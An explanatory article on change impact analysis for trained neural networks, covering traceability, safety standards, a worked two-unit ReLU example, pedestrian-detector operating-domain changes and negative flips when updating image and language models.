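# Change impact analysis for trained neural networks when requirements change

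## What change impact analysis does in written code, and what it lacks in a trained network

Change impact analysis identifies, before a change to a system is released, which parts, behaviours and evidence the change can affect. Engineers do it for hand-written software, especially where a fault could injure someone, as in railway signalling, cars, medical devices and process plants. Rerunning every test after every small change costs too much, and testing only the changed lines misses faults that surface elsewhere, so engineers use the analysis to decide what else to retest.

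Engineers need the same analysis for trained neural networks. A neural network is a program that computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic units, and its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the signals passing between units. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a set of examples. When requirements change, for example because a pedestrian detector must also work at night or a language model must stop repeating an outdated fact, engineers can retrain the network or alter some weights directly. But they usually cannot identify the weights that serve the old requirement and change only those, or predict which inputs will make the new network behave differently.

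### From a changed requirement to a list of tests

Bohner defines change impact analysis as estimating what engineers must modify to accomplish a change and identifying what else may follow from it, a definition quoted in *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (Borg, Alégroth and Runeson, 2017). The international safety standard IEC 61508 includes only the second task. It defines impact analysis as determining the effect of a change to one function or component on other functions, components and systems, as Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues show in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*

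Suppose the maker of an infusion pump has to lower the highest permitted flow rate from 10 to 8 millilitres an hour. The analysis starts in the requirements document, because requirements depend on one another. For example, an alarm that sounds at 9 millilitres an hour no longer makes sense. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) describes a lightly disguised industrial case, a satellite data-link system whose customer wants to replace the network protocol SNMP with a newer technology. Two requirements change because they refer directly to the use of SNMP inside the system. A third changes because it concerns network management functions that the new technology affects. A fourth discusses SNMP but stays the same, because its purpose is to let the system work with other systems. A text search for "SNMP" would wrongly include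 it. The full list of affected requirements is called the impact set.

The engineer gets from the requirements to the code by following trace links, which connect each requirement to the design, code, data and tests that serve it. Recording these links is called traceability. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the simplest kind of link, a comment above a function that gives the number of the requirement behind it. Larger projects add a layer between requirements and code by refining each high-level requirement into low-level requirements, which are precise enough that a programmer can write the code from them without further information. Trace links are useful even when nothing changes, because they help engineers find code that traces to no requirement and may add unwanted functions, as well as requirements that trace to no code and may have been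 forgotten.

In the pump, the links lead to a function that caps the flow rate. The engineer works outwards from it, looking for the functions that call it and those that read the value it sets. Static analysis tools, which examine the program text without running it, can find many of these. Often the most valuable result is learning which parts of the program the change does not affect. If no chain of calls or shared data leads from the cap to the battery monitor, the new limit cannot alter what the monitor does, barring a stray memory write or a timing fault.

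The last step, regression scoping, is deciding which tests to rerun and which to skip. A regression is behaviour that was acceptable before a change and is not acceptable after it. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes regression analysis from regression testing. Regression analysis means reviewing the requirements, design, code and test documents to determine the impact of a change and pick the tests to run. Regression testing means rerunning tests that the program passed before and comparing the results. For the pump, the engineer reruns the tests of the cap, its callers and the alarm, and skips those of the battery monitor and the language menu. That decision is only as reliable as the links it is based on, so the FDA also asks developers to check that tests trace to the code they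 exercise and to the risk analysis.

### Why safety standards require it

The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the maker introduced the defect in a change made after the product was first produced and distributed. The figures are old, and they do not show how many of the makers had analysed the impact of the change and got it wrong.

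IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, makes change impact analysis compulsory. According to an assessors' guide from the 61508 Association (2023), the analysis must identify the software modules that a modification affects and the checks they now need. If the modification affects safety, the project must return to an earlier phase of development. The developer then verifies the changed and affected modules again, runs regression tests and revalidates the complete system. The extent of this work depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how much reliance is placed on the safety function. So even in code, impact analysis mostly saves work on individual modules, and the developer still has to check the whole system. For road vehicles, ISO lists change management among the supporting processes in part 8 of its standard ISO 26262.

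Myklebust and colleagues complain that the standards require the analysis but give no guidance on how to do it. Companies devise their own methods. At the industrial automation company that Borg and colleagues studied, developers answer a template of 12 questions before they commit any change to the source code. Among other things, they must list the modified files with their SIL grades, the documents to update and the test cases to run. The answers go into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An outside assessor reads that argument, and a wrong answer about impact directly weakens it.

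### Where the analysis goes wrong in code

Change impact analysis takes effort in ordinary software too, and neural networks should be judged with that in mind. The system in the study by Borg and colleagues has more than a million lines of code, dates back to the 1980s and has a SIL 2 certificate, and the company had spent years improving its trace links. Of the 14 engineers interviewed, three found traceability very useful for impact analysis, three said it did not support their work at all, and most of the others found it somewhat helpful. Engineers maintained some links by hand in a large spreadsheet, and the links for older parts of the system were incomplete. Several engineers relied on memory, colleagues, or how somebody had resolved a similar issue before.

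The study records opinions at one company, so it doesn't measure how often engineers miss impacts. It does show how an engineer arrives at the answer "no impact". One engineer searched the architecture model and related documents, asked colleagues, and concluded, "Either there was nothing to find, or I didn't find it."

Figures on how well impact analysis works come from tests of tools. Etezadi and colleagues built one that gives a large language model the change request and the full list of requirements and asks it to identify the affected ones. On an industrial dataset not used in development, the tool found 85.7% of the affected requirements, and the engineer had to review only 3.0% of all requirements. When the tool also retrieved domain documents, it found 95.8%, and the engineer had to review 3.4%. The tool saves a lot of review work, but it still misses one affected requirement in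 seven, or one in 24 with the documents.

Still, missing a dependency in code is a repairable error, because the call or shared variable is in the program text. Somebody can find it later and record the link for next time.

### What stands in for code and requirements in a network

Aravantinos and Diehl took each document and product of a conventional safety project and looked for its counterpart in a project that trains a deep neural network. The table lists what they found.

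| Hand-written software | Trained network |
| --- | --- |
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements, as before |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training dataset, network architecture, learning configuration |
| Source code | Architecture used in operation, and weight values |
| High-level tests | Validation and test datasets |
| Low-level tests | No counterpart |

The argument depends on the second row. A low-level requirement is whatever suffices to write the code. For a network, what suffices to generate the weights is the data, the architecture and the learning configuration, which covers everything else that influences training, including the measure of error, the learning rate, the random seeds, and even the software and hardware versions. The paper also explains why no finer requirements exist. Engineers use networks for tasks such as vision, where decades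 of attempts to split the problem into programmable sub-problems did worse than training. Engineers who could write low-level requirements for such a task could probably write the code as well.

In the right-hand column, a changed requirement leads to the training data, and perhaps to the learning configuration. The next step is a training run, which produces all the weights together. Developers should record which version of the dataset produced which set of weights, since people easily lose track of it. But that record only links the whole dataset to the whole set of weights. No link runs from a single requirement to the weights that serve it, so the analysis has no starting point within the network. The tests don't help either. Without low-level requirements there are no low-level tests to select from, and the remaining tests are large datasets on which nobody expects a perfect score.

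Aravantinos and Diehl rejected the idea of building the missing links by computing which training examples most influenced each weight. In 2018 they saw no way to interpret the role of a single neuron, and reviewers cannot use a link they don't understand as a justification. They proposed keeping two other records. The first ties each training example to one part of the intended operating conditions, such as roundabouts or one-way streets. Developers of pedestrian detectors have approached the problem with this kind of tracing, through data and safety arguments. The second is a history of trial and error that links each new version of the network to the previous one and gives each version's value on an agreed quality metric, so that a reviewer can see that each step was an improvement.

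A history like that justifies the development but does not bound the effects of a change. The metric is one value for the whole network, and it can rise even when the new version gets wrong some inputs that the old one handled correctly (negative flips). Aravantinos and Diehl also assume that the dataset never changes, but a changed requirement will often be the reason for collecting new data. They did not test the proposal on a real project. They include the reviews from the safety conference SAFECOMP, which rejected the paper. One reviewer objected that tracing requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil them. That objection seems right, but it does not undermine the diagnosis in the table, which is the part that matters for impact analysis.

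### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the same difficulty in maintaining machine learning systems, which they called entanglement, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. If the distribution of values in one input feature shifts, the weights on all the other features may shift too, whether engineers retrain the model from scratch or let it adapt as data arrive. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect. For example, if a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, removing the room count and retraining will normally increase the weight on floor area, because that weight now has to account for part of what the room count explained. Sculley and colleagues named this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extended it to learning settings, sampling methods,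 data selection and nearly every other adjustment.

The slogan is stronger than the argument for it. The paper draws on experience with live systems, reports no experiment, and claims only that the other weights *may* all change. Even if every weight changes, the outputs may not all change noticeably. Still, regression scoping depends on the assumption that a part nobody meant to touch has stayed the same, and the principle rules that assumption out.

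They also contrast code dependencies, which compilers and linkers can find by static analysis, with dependencies on data, for which few comparable tools exist. If static analysis were applied to the network itself, in an ordinary densely connected network with a single output, it would correctly report that the output depends on every weight, because a path of multiplications and additions leads from each weight to the output. It would not produce a useful negative result like the one in the pump example, where no path leads to the battery monitor.

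Sculley and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first is to train separate models and combine their answers, which works where the problem splits naturally into parts. Elsewhere it can bring the entanglement back, because combined models often do well only when their errors are unrelated. Improving one model can then lower the accuracy of the whole if its remaining errors now coincide with those of the others. The second remedy is to watch for changes in the predictions as they occur, preferably in each slice of the data. This detects a change only after it has happened, and only in the slices that someone thought to watch.

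CACE describes changes that pass through training. An engineer who alters a weight directly skips training, so it is not obvious that everything has to change.

### One weight in a network with two units

The smallest useful example has one input x, between 0 and 4, and two units:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1)

Each unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units is called a ReLU network, after "rectified linear unit". The first unit is active when x is above 0, and the second is active only when x is above 1. The output therefore rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls along the line 2 − x, so f(3) = −1 and f(4) = −2.

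Suppose a new requirement is that f(3) must be at least 0. One way to meet it is to change the weight −2 to −1.5, which makes the output at 3 equal to 3 − 1.5·2 = 0. The change has no effect up to x = 1, because the second unit gives zero there. Above 1 the unit gives x − 1, so the output rises by 0.5·(x − 1), which is 0.5 at x = 2, 1 at x = 3 and 1.5 at x = 4. The edit therefore raises the output at every input above 1, although the requirement concerned only x = 3.

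In code, an engineer could write an if-statement that returns 0 when x equals 3 and calls the old function otherwise. Anyone who reads it can see that the output stays the same for every other input. A ReLU network cannot isolate the change this way, however many units it has, because its output is a continuous function of its input. If the output changes at 3, it must also change at inputs close to 3. Three additional units could confine the change to a narrow spike between 2.9 and 3.1.

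The narrowest change is not always what people want, though. With the if-statement in place, the output at 2.99 is still −0.99. If whoever wrote the requirement had inputs around 3 in mind, the code satisfies the requirement as written, but the network comes closer to its purpose. Much of the reason for training networks is that a change at one input also affects neighbouring inputs, which also makes the changes hard to contain.

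The affected set was easy to find in the example because the network's two units divide the range from 0 to 4 into only two linear regions. A linear region is a range of inputs over which the same units are active and the network acts as one linear function. One can list both regions and see where the edited weight has an effect. The number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. A single layer of 100 units on ten inputs can produce about 19 trillion regions, and an image has many thousands of inputs, so nobody can list the regions one by one in a network with millions of units. In a network with more layers, the edited weight also changes what later units receive, which switches some of them on or off and moves the borders of the regions.

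Even a correct list might not help much. An engineer can compare a set like "all x above 1" with a requirement, but a region in the space of all possible images is a long system of inequalities over pixel values, and the engineer can't tell from reading them whether the region contains cyclists at dusk. Ordinary retraining also changes most of the weights at once, whereas the example changed only one.

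### Changed inputs and bounded impact

Let f be the old network, g the new one, and X the set of inputs the system may receive. The changed inputs are all x in X for which g(x) differs from f(x). In the example, these are the inputs greater than 1 and at most 4.

Which inputs count as changed depends on what counts as output, so that has to be defined first. Suppose the surrounding system uses only whether the output is negative. The old network gives a negative output for every x above 2, and the edited one for every x above 3. For the same edit to the weights, the set of changed inputs is then smaller than if any change in the output value counted, and contains only those above 2 and up to 3. Similarly, an edit to an image classifier can shift the score of every image but change the label of only a few.

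Bounded impact is a justified claim, made without testing every input, that all changed inputs lie inside a stated set S, or that g(x) and f(x) differ by at most a stated amount ε for every x in X. For the edit above, S is the range above 1, ε is 1.5, and the justification is the calculation already given. If S is all of X, the claim is useless because it holds for any edit. The claim is more useful when S or ε is smaller, and when engineers can relate S to something in the requirements.

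Tests alone do not establish it. If an engineer draws 10,000 inputs at random and finds no difference between the networks, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.03% of inputs from the same source are changed inputs. This result limits how common the changed inputs are, but not where they lie or how large the differences on them may be. It also no longer applies when the inputs come from a different source, such as when a system moves to a new city or hospital.

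People who call a change small may mean that few weights changed, that the output changed on few inputs, or that none of those changes matters for safety. Two other edits to the example also meet the new requirement, and like the first, each alters one number. One raises the threshold of the second unit from 1 to 1.5, and the other raises the weight on the first unit from 1 to 4/3.

| x | Old output | Weight −2 becomes −1.5 | Threshold 1 becomes 1.5 | First weight 1 becomes 4/3 |
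| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.67 |

In this network, the number of altered weights is a poor guide to how much the output changes. Raising the first weight changes the output for every x above 0, while the other two edits leave it unchanged for x up to 1. Doubling the weight and the threshold inside the second unit, so that it computes max(0, 2x − 2), and halving the weight on its output from −2 to −1 alters three numbers but leaves the network's output the same for every x.

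The set of changed inputs also doesn't determine whether a change is safe. Changing the weight to −1.5 and moving the threshold both change the output on the same inputs, all those above 1. Suppose an older requirement, still in force, is that the output at x = 4 be at most −1. The old network met it with an output of −2. Changing the weight raises that output to −0.5, which breaks the requirement, while moving the threshold raises it to −1, which just meets it.

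A bound on the size of the difference can show that a test is unnecessary, if the engineer also knows how far the old output was from its limit. At x = 4, the old output was 1 below its limit. Moving the threshold changes the output by at most 1 anywhere, so the older requirement still holds and the engineer can skip its test. The bound for the weight edit is 1.5, which exceeds the margin, so the test has to run again.

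## Widening the operating conditions of a pedestrian detector

A pedestrian detector is the part of an automated driving system that finds people in camera images. If it misses someone, the car may hit them, and if it reports someone who isn't there, the car may brake hard and be hit from behind. The developers specify the conditions in which the detector has to work, such as road types, weather and time of day, in an operational design domain (ODD). When a manufacturer decides that a car built for daylight should also drive at night, the ODD changes first, and someone then has to work out what else must change.

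*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that traces the effects of a change in the detector's input space, the range of images the detector may receive. The tool identifies effects on datasets, performance requirements and the safety argument, the part of a safety case that connects the evidence to the claim of safety. It then recommends how engineers should handle each effect. It analyses the documents and data around the network, not the network's weights.

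### How the analysis proceeds

Safety engineers have traditionally done this work by hand. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, describe how engineers decide whether each piece of evidence still supports its claim, check that the argument reflects any new requirements, and review its logic. Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021), in *Safety Case Maintenance*, reviewed the tools that researchers had proposed to speed this up and found that industry still worked manually, at high cost and with errors. The tools also marked more of a safety case as affected than really was. Marking the whole case would ensure that nothing was missed, but engineers would then have to check all of it. The tools also seldom estimated how large an effect was.

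The 2022 tool is meant to identify the impact accurately and partly automatically. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* states that engineers have to model the operating conditions, the safety documents and the dependencies between them before any program can trace a change. A model stores each requirement or claim as an object with links that a program can follow, while only a reader can follow the links in an ordinary text document. Cârlan and Gauerhof's team built its models in FASTEN, an open-source framework from the German research institute fortiss for trying out new safety engineering tools.

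The tool deals with one kind of safety argument, that the data used to develop the network are sufficient. When the input space changes, qualitative and quantitative analyses determine the effect on the other items in the project. The engineer receives recommendations and decides what to do with them. The team demonstrated the approach on one pedestrian detection component. This shows that the approach can work, but not how often it would overlook an affected dataset or claim elsewhere.

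### The links that a change follows

Gauerhof and four colleagues at Bosch had worked out the necessary links a year earlier, in a paper that Gauerhof (2024) reprints in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*. To compensate for the missing links between requirements and weights, the paper proposes explicit links between everything else that developers produce.

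The chain runs from the operational design domain (ODD) to the hazard analysis and then to the safety requirements. The ODD also determines the data requirements, the plan for recording images, and a model of the input space that adds the properties of cameras and other sensors. These requirements are linked to the datasets, the training procedure and the tests. The datasets are also linked to training and testing, and the trained network is linked to its test results. Developers record every link in both directions so that they can also trace a poor test result back to the data or requirement behind it.

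The Bosch paper follows one requirement through the links, using an experiment by Lyssenko and others. The requirement was that a detector's misses should count for more the closer the pedestrian is to the car. Testing this required the distance to every pedestrian in the images, so the data requirements and labels had to include it. The usual score, an average over all pedestrians, was no longer suitable. Lyssenko's team generated their images in a driving simulator that did not mark pedestrians individually, so they had to separate them afterwards and attach a distance to each. If the old images had been recorded street scenes without distance measurements, they might have been useless for this test. Gauerhof and her colleagues warn that a changed requirement can make existing data unusable in this way.

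### Adding night driving

The following example applies Gauerhof's links to a change from day to night. The detector, its requirement and all the numbers are invented, and the example does not reproduce the 2022 tool's output.

Suppose the ODD covers daylight in three kinds of weather on two types of road, which makes six combinations. The detector may miss at most 2% of nearby pedestrians in each combination, and the test set contains 1,000 labelled pedestrians for each, or 6,000 in all. Adding night doubles the combinations to 12.

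| Item | Effect of adding night (invented example) |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard analysis | Engineers must assess driving in the dark |
| Performance requirement | Six new combinations need a limit on misses |
| Data requirements and recording plan | Both must include night images, with and without street lighting |
| Labelling instructions | They must cover people who are only partly visible in the dark |
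| Training set | Daytime images stay usable, night images are missing |
| Test set | Daytime images stay usable, six combinations are empty |
| Claim that the data cover the ODD | No longer supported |
| Network | Developers retrain it |
| Test results | All of them describe the old network |
| Claim that misses stay within the limit | Needs new results for all 12 combinations |

A qualitative analysis of this change would list the affected items. A quantitative analysis would also show that the test set now covers half the combinations instead of all of them, and that testing night as thoroughly as day takes another 6,000 labelled pedestrians. The engineer could then estimate the cost of the change before anyone records new images. The 2% limit would need a separate decision, because the hazard analysis may require a different limit at night.

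The same change can take far less work in another project. Gauerhof trained and tested her own detector on JAAD, a public dataset of 346 video clips with about 82,000 images, which already includes night scenes. A developer who used it would first check whether it had enough night images and whether they were varied enough. Rabe's doctoral proposal, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, aims to formalize this relation between data and operating conditions so that developers can check one against the other.

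### What happens to the daytime results

The daytime images in the table remain valid because their labels are still correct after the change, but the daytime test results are out of date because they describe the old network. In Gauerhof's scheme, the new night images are linked to the test results through the trained network. The network has no internal links that would confine their effect to night-time detection, so a change in the weights puts every test result in doubt.

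*The missing link* (2021) makes the same division, but for a change in the component instead of the requirements. It presents a safety case for perception components and describes how the case changes when developers replace the component, which may happen often if they keep retraining. The argument's structure stays the same because it depends on the task, not the network, and the test datasets also stay the same. Only the lowest-level claims, each of which states a limit on how often the component misperceives in a particular situation, depend directly on the network. Developers must recompute or recheck those limits, and software can then update the higher claims automatically.

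The paper concludes that the impact of a new component is well localised. This is true of the safety case, where most of the text survives, but the effect on testing is broad because every claim about the network's measured performance needs rechecking. The developer avoids rewriting the argument and collecting the old test data again, but still has to run the new network on all of that data.

Even a full rerun can fail to show that the retrained network makes new errors. Suppose, again as an invented case, that the old network missed 60 of the 6,000 daytime pedestrians and the retrained one also misses 60, with no combination above the 2% limit. The claim in the safety case still holds. But 25 of the 60 people the retrained network misses may be people the old one detected, perhaps mostly people with umbrellas, while it now detects 25 whom the old one missed. Only an image-by-image comparison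 would reveal the 25 new misses, which are called negative flips.

The analysis gives engineers a bounded list of documents and data to revisit, which they would otherwise assemble from memory, but it does not bound the impact on the network itself. Cârlan and Gauerhof's team set out to analyse the safety case. A statement about the retrained network's daytime behaviour would require some analysis of both that network and the original.

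### Formal checks of the argument

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes a way to make safety arguments easier for software to check. Engineers tag the parts of an argument and express each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula. After a change, they can query the argument for evidence that no longer holds. For the detector, such a query could flag a night-time miss rate of 3% against a limit of 2%, but only after someone has measured the new rate.

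Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, formalise the argument further. An assurance case is like a safety case, but may also argue for properties other than safety. They consider families of related products in which each optional feature may be present or absent. With 20 optional features there can be more than a million products, too many to analyse one at a time. Their method analyses all the assurance cases together to identify which parts a change has put out of date. They require the result for each product to match that of analysing it separately. They built a tool for this and tried it on a product line of medical devices.

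One of their argument templates shows what formality adds, and applying it to night driving is again an illustration. Let S be the set of conditions in which a property P must hold. The template splits S into smaller sets X₁, …, Xₙ and requires a separate argument that P holds in each. The split is sound only if the smaller sets together cover all of S:

S ⊆ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

If the smaller sets cover only daylight and S now includes night, the condition fails, and a program can detect this without an engineer's judgement. Adding a set for night satisfies the condition again. The arguments for the daylight sets keep their wording, but if P is "the network detects nearby pedestrians", their evidence is out of date because retraining has changed the network that P refers to.

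Murphy and colleagues also give an example in which the evidence can be as formal as the argument. A design model of a device must always reach a safe state after an alarm, and a model checker, a program that examines all possible sequences of states, can prove that it does. If the design changes, the developer reruns the checker and gets a definite answer. The pedestrian detector has no comparable specification, so a more rigorous argument makes it clearer which test results can no longer be relied on, but cannot show that an old result still holds for the new network.

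### What the automotive standards require

Four documents are relevant to a change like this. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists the editions of three: ISO 26262:2018 on functional safety, ISO 21448:2022 on hazards that arise without a malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800:2024 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The fourth is UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, whose third edition dates from 2023.

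Clause 8 of ISO 26262 Part 8 covers change management and calls for a change management plan. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) describes what this plan should contain for a machine-learned component that developers keep updating. The plan should cover the events that could trigger a change, including planned updates, anomalies in the field and outdated requirements. One of the paper's examples is a new law that requires additional test cases and so leads to retraining.

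According to Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, ISO 26262 and UL 4600 both prescribe that the developer first analyse the impact of a change and then update the safety case according to the findings. The developer may therefore not have to repeat all verification, since evidence that the change demonstrably does not affect can stay. A developer who replaces a camera bracket may be able to show that the change does not affect the results of many tests. After retraining, the developer would have to show that the evidence about the network's daytime behaviour is unaffected, and the analyses described above offer no means of doing so.

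ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the ISO 26262 development cycle to AI, and it covers the AI system and its models (*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800 shifts the emphasis from the implementation to data and tools. It also criticises the document for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. In the night example, someone would have to set the new limit on missed pedestrians before ISO/PAS 8800 could help to verify that the detector meets it.

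ISO/PAS 8800 requires re-approval of any modified AI system before it returns to operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). An approver could in principle accept some old evidence instead of requiring every test to be repeated, but the developer would need a reason why results from the old network apply to the new one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that act physically, holds more generally that evidence for one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change.

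None of these documents gives the developer of a retrained detector a clear way to skip tests. *Transfer Assurance*, a paper from the University of York, describes current practice as requiring a full assessment and a new safety case after retraining. For medical devices, however, the US regulator can authorise specified changes in advance. The York paper argues that the effort should be proportionate to the size of the change to the model, so that updating networks in service is practical. But the size of that change is hard to measure. The paper says that developers may be unable to predict how even small changes in the data affect the network. The number of night images added is therefore a poor measure of how much daytime testing the new detector needs.

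## Replacing a whole model with a newer version

The developers of the pedestrian detector retrained their own network to meet a requirement they could write down. Many organisations instead use a model that another company trained, and switch to its successor when one comes out. A firm that runs a customer-service assistant on a language model might switch because the newer version scores higher on public benchmarks, in which case the new requirement is little more than "better on average". The weights, architecture and training data may all differ between the versions, so any of the assistant's behaviour could change. The firm has to find regressions by running the new model and checking its answers.

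### Counting negative flips

Suppose a developer runs both models on the same 1,000 labelled inputs. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 920. An input-by-input comparison might look like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 870 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 |

The 30 inputs at the top right are negative flips, and the 50 at the bottom left are positive flips, which are errors that the new model corrects. The difference is the gain of 20 right answers. The same gain could come from 20 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 100 positive and 80 negative.

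Published work expresses the number as a rate, but not always the same rate. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers at Amazon, divide the negative flips by all inputs:

30 / 1,000 = 3.0%

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the inputs that the old model got right:

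30 / 900 = 3.3%

The negative flip rate over all test examples equals the rate over examples the old model got right, multiplied by the old model's accuracy. The two rates are therefore close when the old model is accurate and far apart when it is weak. On MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 mathematics problems, Sheng and Lu counted 248 negative flips between versions 0.2 and 0.3 of the language model Mistral 7B. They report a rate of 55.2%, which is the share of the 449 problems the old version had solved. Dividing by all 5,000 problems instead gives about 5%. Flip rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

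*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) divides the number of negative flips by the new model's total errors. In the example, that is 30 out of 80, so 37.5% of the new model's errors are new to users. Yan and colleagues compare the number of flips with the number expected if the two models made their errors independently. The new model is wrong on 8% of inputs, so it would be expected to get 72 of the 900 inputs that the old model got right wrong. There are only 30 flips, so the models share far more errors than they would if their errors were independent.

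### Retraining alone produces flips

Negative flips often have causes other than the developer's changes. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy were right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the test images with no gain in accuracy.

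Cai and colleagues found the same in language software. They trained programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, changed only the random seed, and still measured a negative flip rate of at least 1.55% of all predictions. In another test, they replaced a pretrained language model inside a voice-assistant parser with a larger one. Accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, but 3.32% of the test sentences flipped from right to wrong. They distinguish these flips from the forgetting that can follow further training on new data alone, because their new models had seen all the old training data.

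To measure the effect of a new dataset or architecture, a developer therefore needs a baseline, obtained by retraining the old configuration with a different seed and counting the flips. Only flips in excess of that count are evidence about the change itself, though any flip can affect users who relied on the old answer.

### Training the new model to keep old answers

For several years researchers mainly tried to reduce the number of flips during training. Yan and colleagues called their goal positive-congruent training, which means lowering the error rate and the negative flip rate together. Their method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

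penalty = sum over training images of (α + β · r) · D

Here D is the distance between the old and new models' output scores for an image, and r is 1 if the old model classified the image correctly and 0 otherwise. With the values that worked best, α = 1 and β = 5, a difference from the old model's scores is penalized six times as heavily on images that the old model classified correctly. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary distillation, which trains the new model to match the old model's scores equally strongly on all images, including those the old model misclassified.

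The table shows the results on ImageNet for one version of the method, with flip rates over all inputs.

| What changed | Flip rate, ordinary training | Flip rate, focal distillation | New model's error rate, ordinary → distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing except the training run | 6.44% | 2.35% | 30.29% → 30.47% |
| Larger network | 4.89% | 2.92% | 25.85% → 26.53% |
| Twice as many images per class | 3.98% | 2.85% | 23.65% → 24.77% |
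| 1,000 classes instead of 500 | 8.05% | 7.37% | 23.65% → 25.11% |

Only the last row resembles a changed requirement, since the classifier has to recognise 500 more kinds of object. It has the most flips, counted on images of the original 500 classes. Distillation removed less than a tenth of them, and helped most in updates that added no new requirement. Some of the flips in the last row are hard to avoid, because the new model has twice as many labels to choose from.

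Yan and colleagues reduced the flip rate further, to 1.70%, by replacing the old and new models each with an ensemble of 16 networks whose scores they averaged. The error rate did not get worse, but each ensemble had 187 million weights instead of 12 million, and they judged this approach impractical for large-scale use.

Later work looked for cheaper methods. Cai and colleagues let the new model propose several answers and used the old model to choose among them, which requires keeping the old model in service. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, started training from the old weights and then blended the two sets:

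blended weight = α · old weight + (1 − α) · new weight

A larger α keeps the model closer to its old behaviour, but if α is too large, the model loses the accuracy gained from the new data. On three text classification datasets, the method cut negative flips by up to a factor of three while keeping the improved accuracy. It works only when both versions have the same architecture, and the developer has to find a suitable α by testing.

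*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Apple, extended the effort to large language models. It considers developers who train a small adapter, a set of additional weights, to fit a pretrained base model to a task such as summarising conversations. When the supplier releases a new base model, the developer has to train a new adapter, and some answers flip. MUSCLE trains that new adapter further on the same task data. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the procedure checks whether the model being trained predicts the correct next token. If it does, training moves its output probabilities towards those the new model gave before this further training, and otherwise towards those of the old model with its own adapter.

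For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday language understanding, MUSCLE lowered the flip rate from 10.27% to 6.10%, a reduction of about 40%. Accuracy also rose from 72.91% to 79.53%, which means the error rate fell by about a quarter. Because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to flip, a good part of the 40% reduction may come from better answers in general rather than closer agreement with the old model. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from both task models.

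Other updates gained much less. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, both small Microsoft models, the flip rate on HellaSwag rose slightly, from 3.09% to 3.33%. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, the flip rate on school mathematics barely changed and accuracy fell by three points. Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of those problems, so little of its behaviour was worth preserving.

Checking only whether each answer is right or wrong also misses some changes that matter to users. Echterhoff and colleagues separately count cases where the model replaces one wrong answer with another, since people may have learned to work around the old mistake. For summaries, which have no single right answer, they count a negative flip whenever the new summary has less word overlap with a reference text than the old one did. By that measure, between 33% and 55% of summaries got worse in ordinary updates, though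 many of those drops may be too small for a reader to notice.

All these methods reduce the number of flips, but none identifies which inputs will still produce them. Most also require access to the weights or the training process, which a company that rents a model over the internet does not have.

### Looking for a warning signal

A developer could concentrate testing on the inputs a new model is likely to get wrong if some measurable property identified them. Sheng and Lu looked for such a property in five real updates, each within a model family: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 7B version 0.2 to 0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. All these models have between 7 and 9 billion weights, which anyone can download. They treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a boundary case because the new model was so much stronger.

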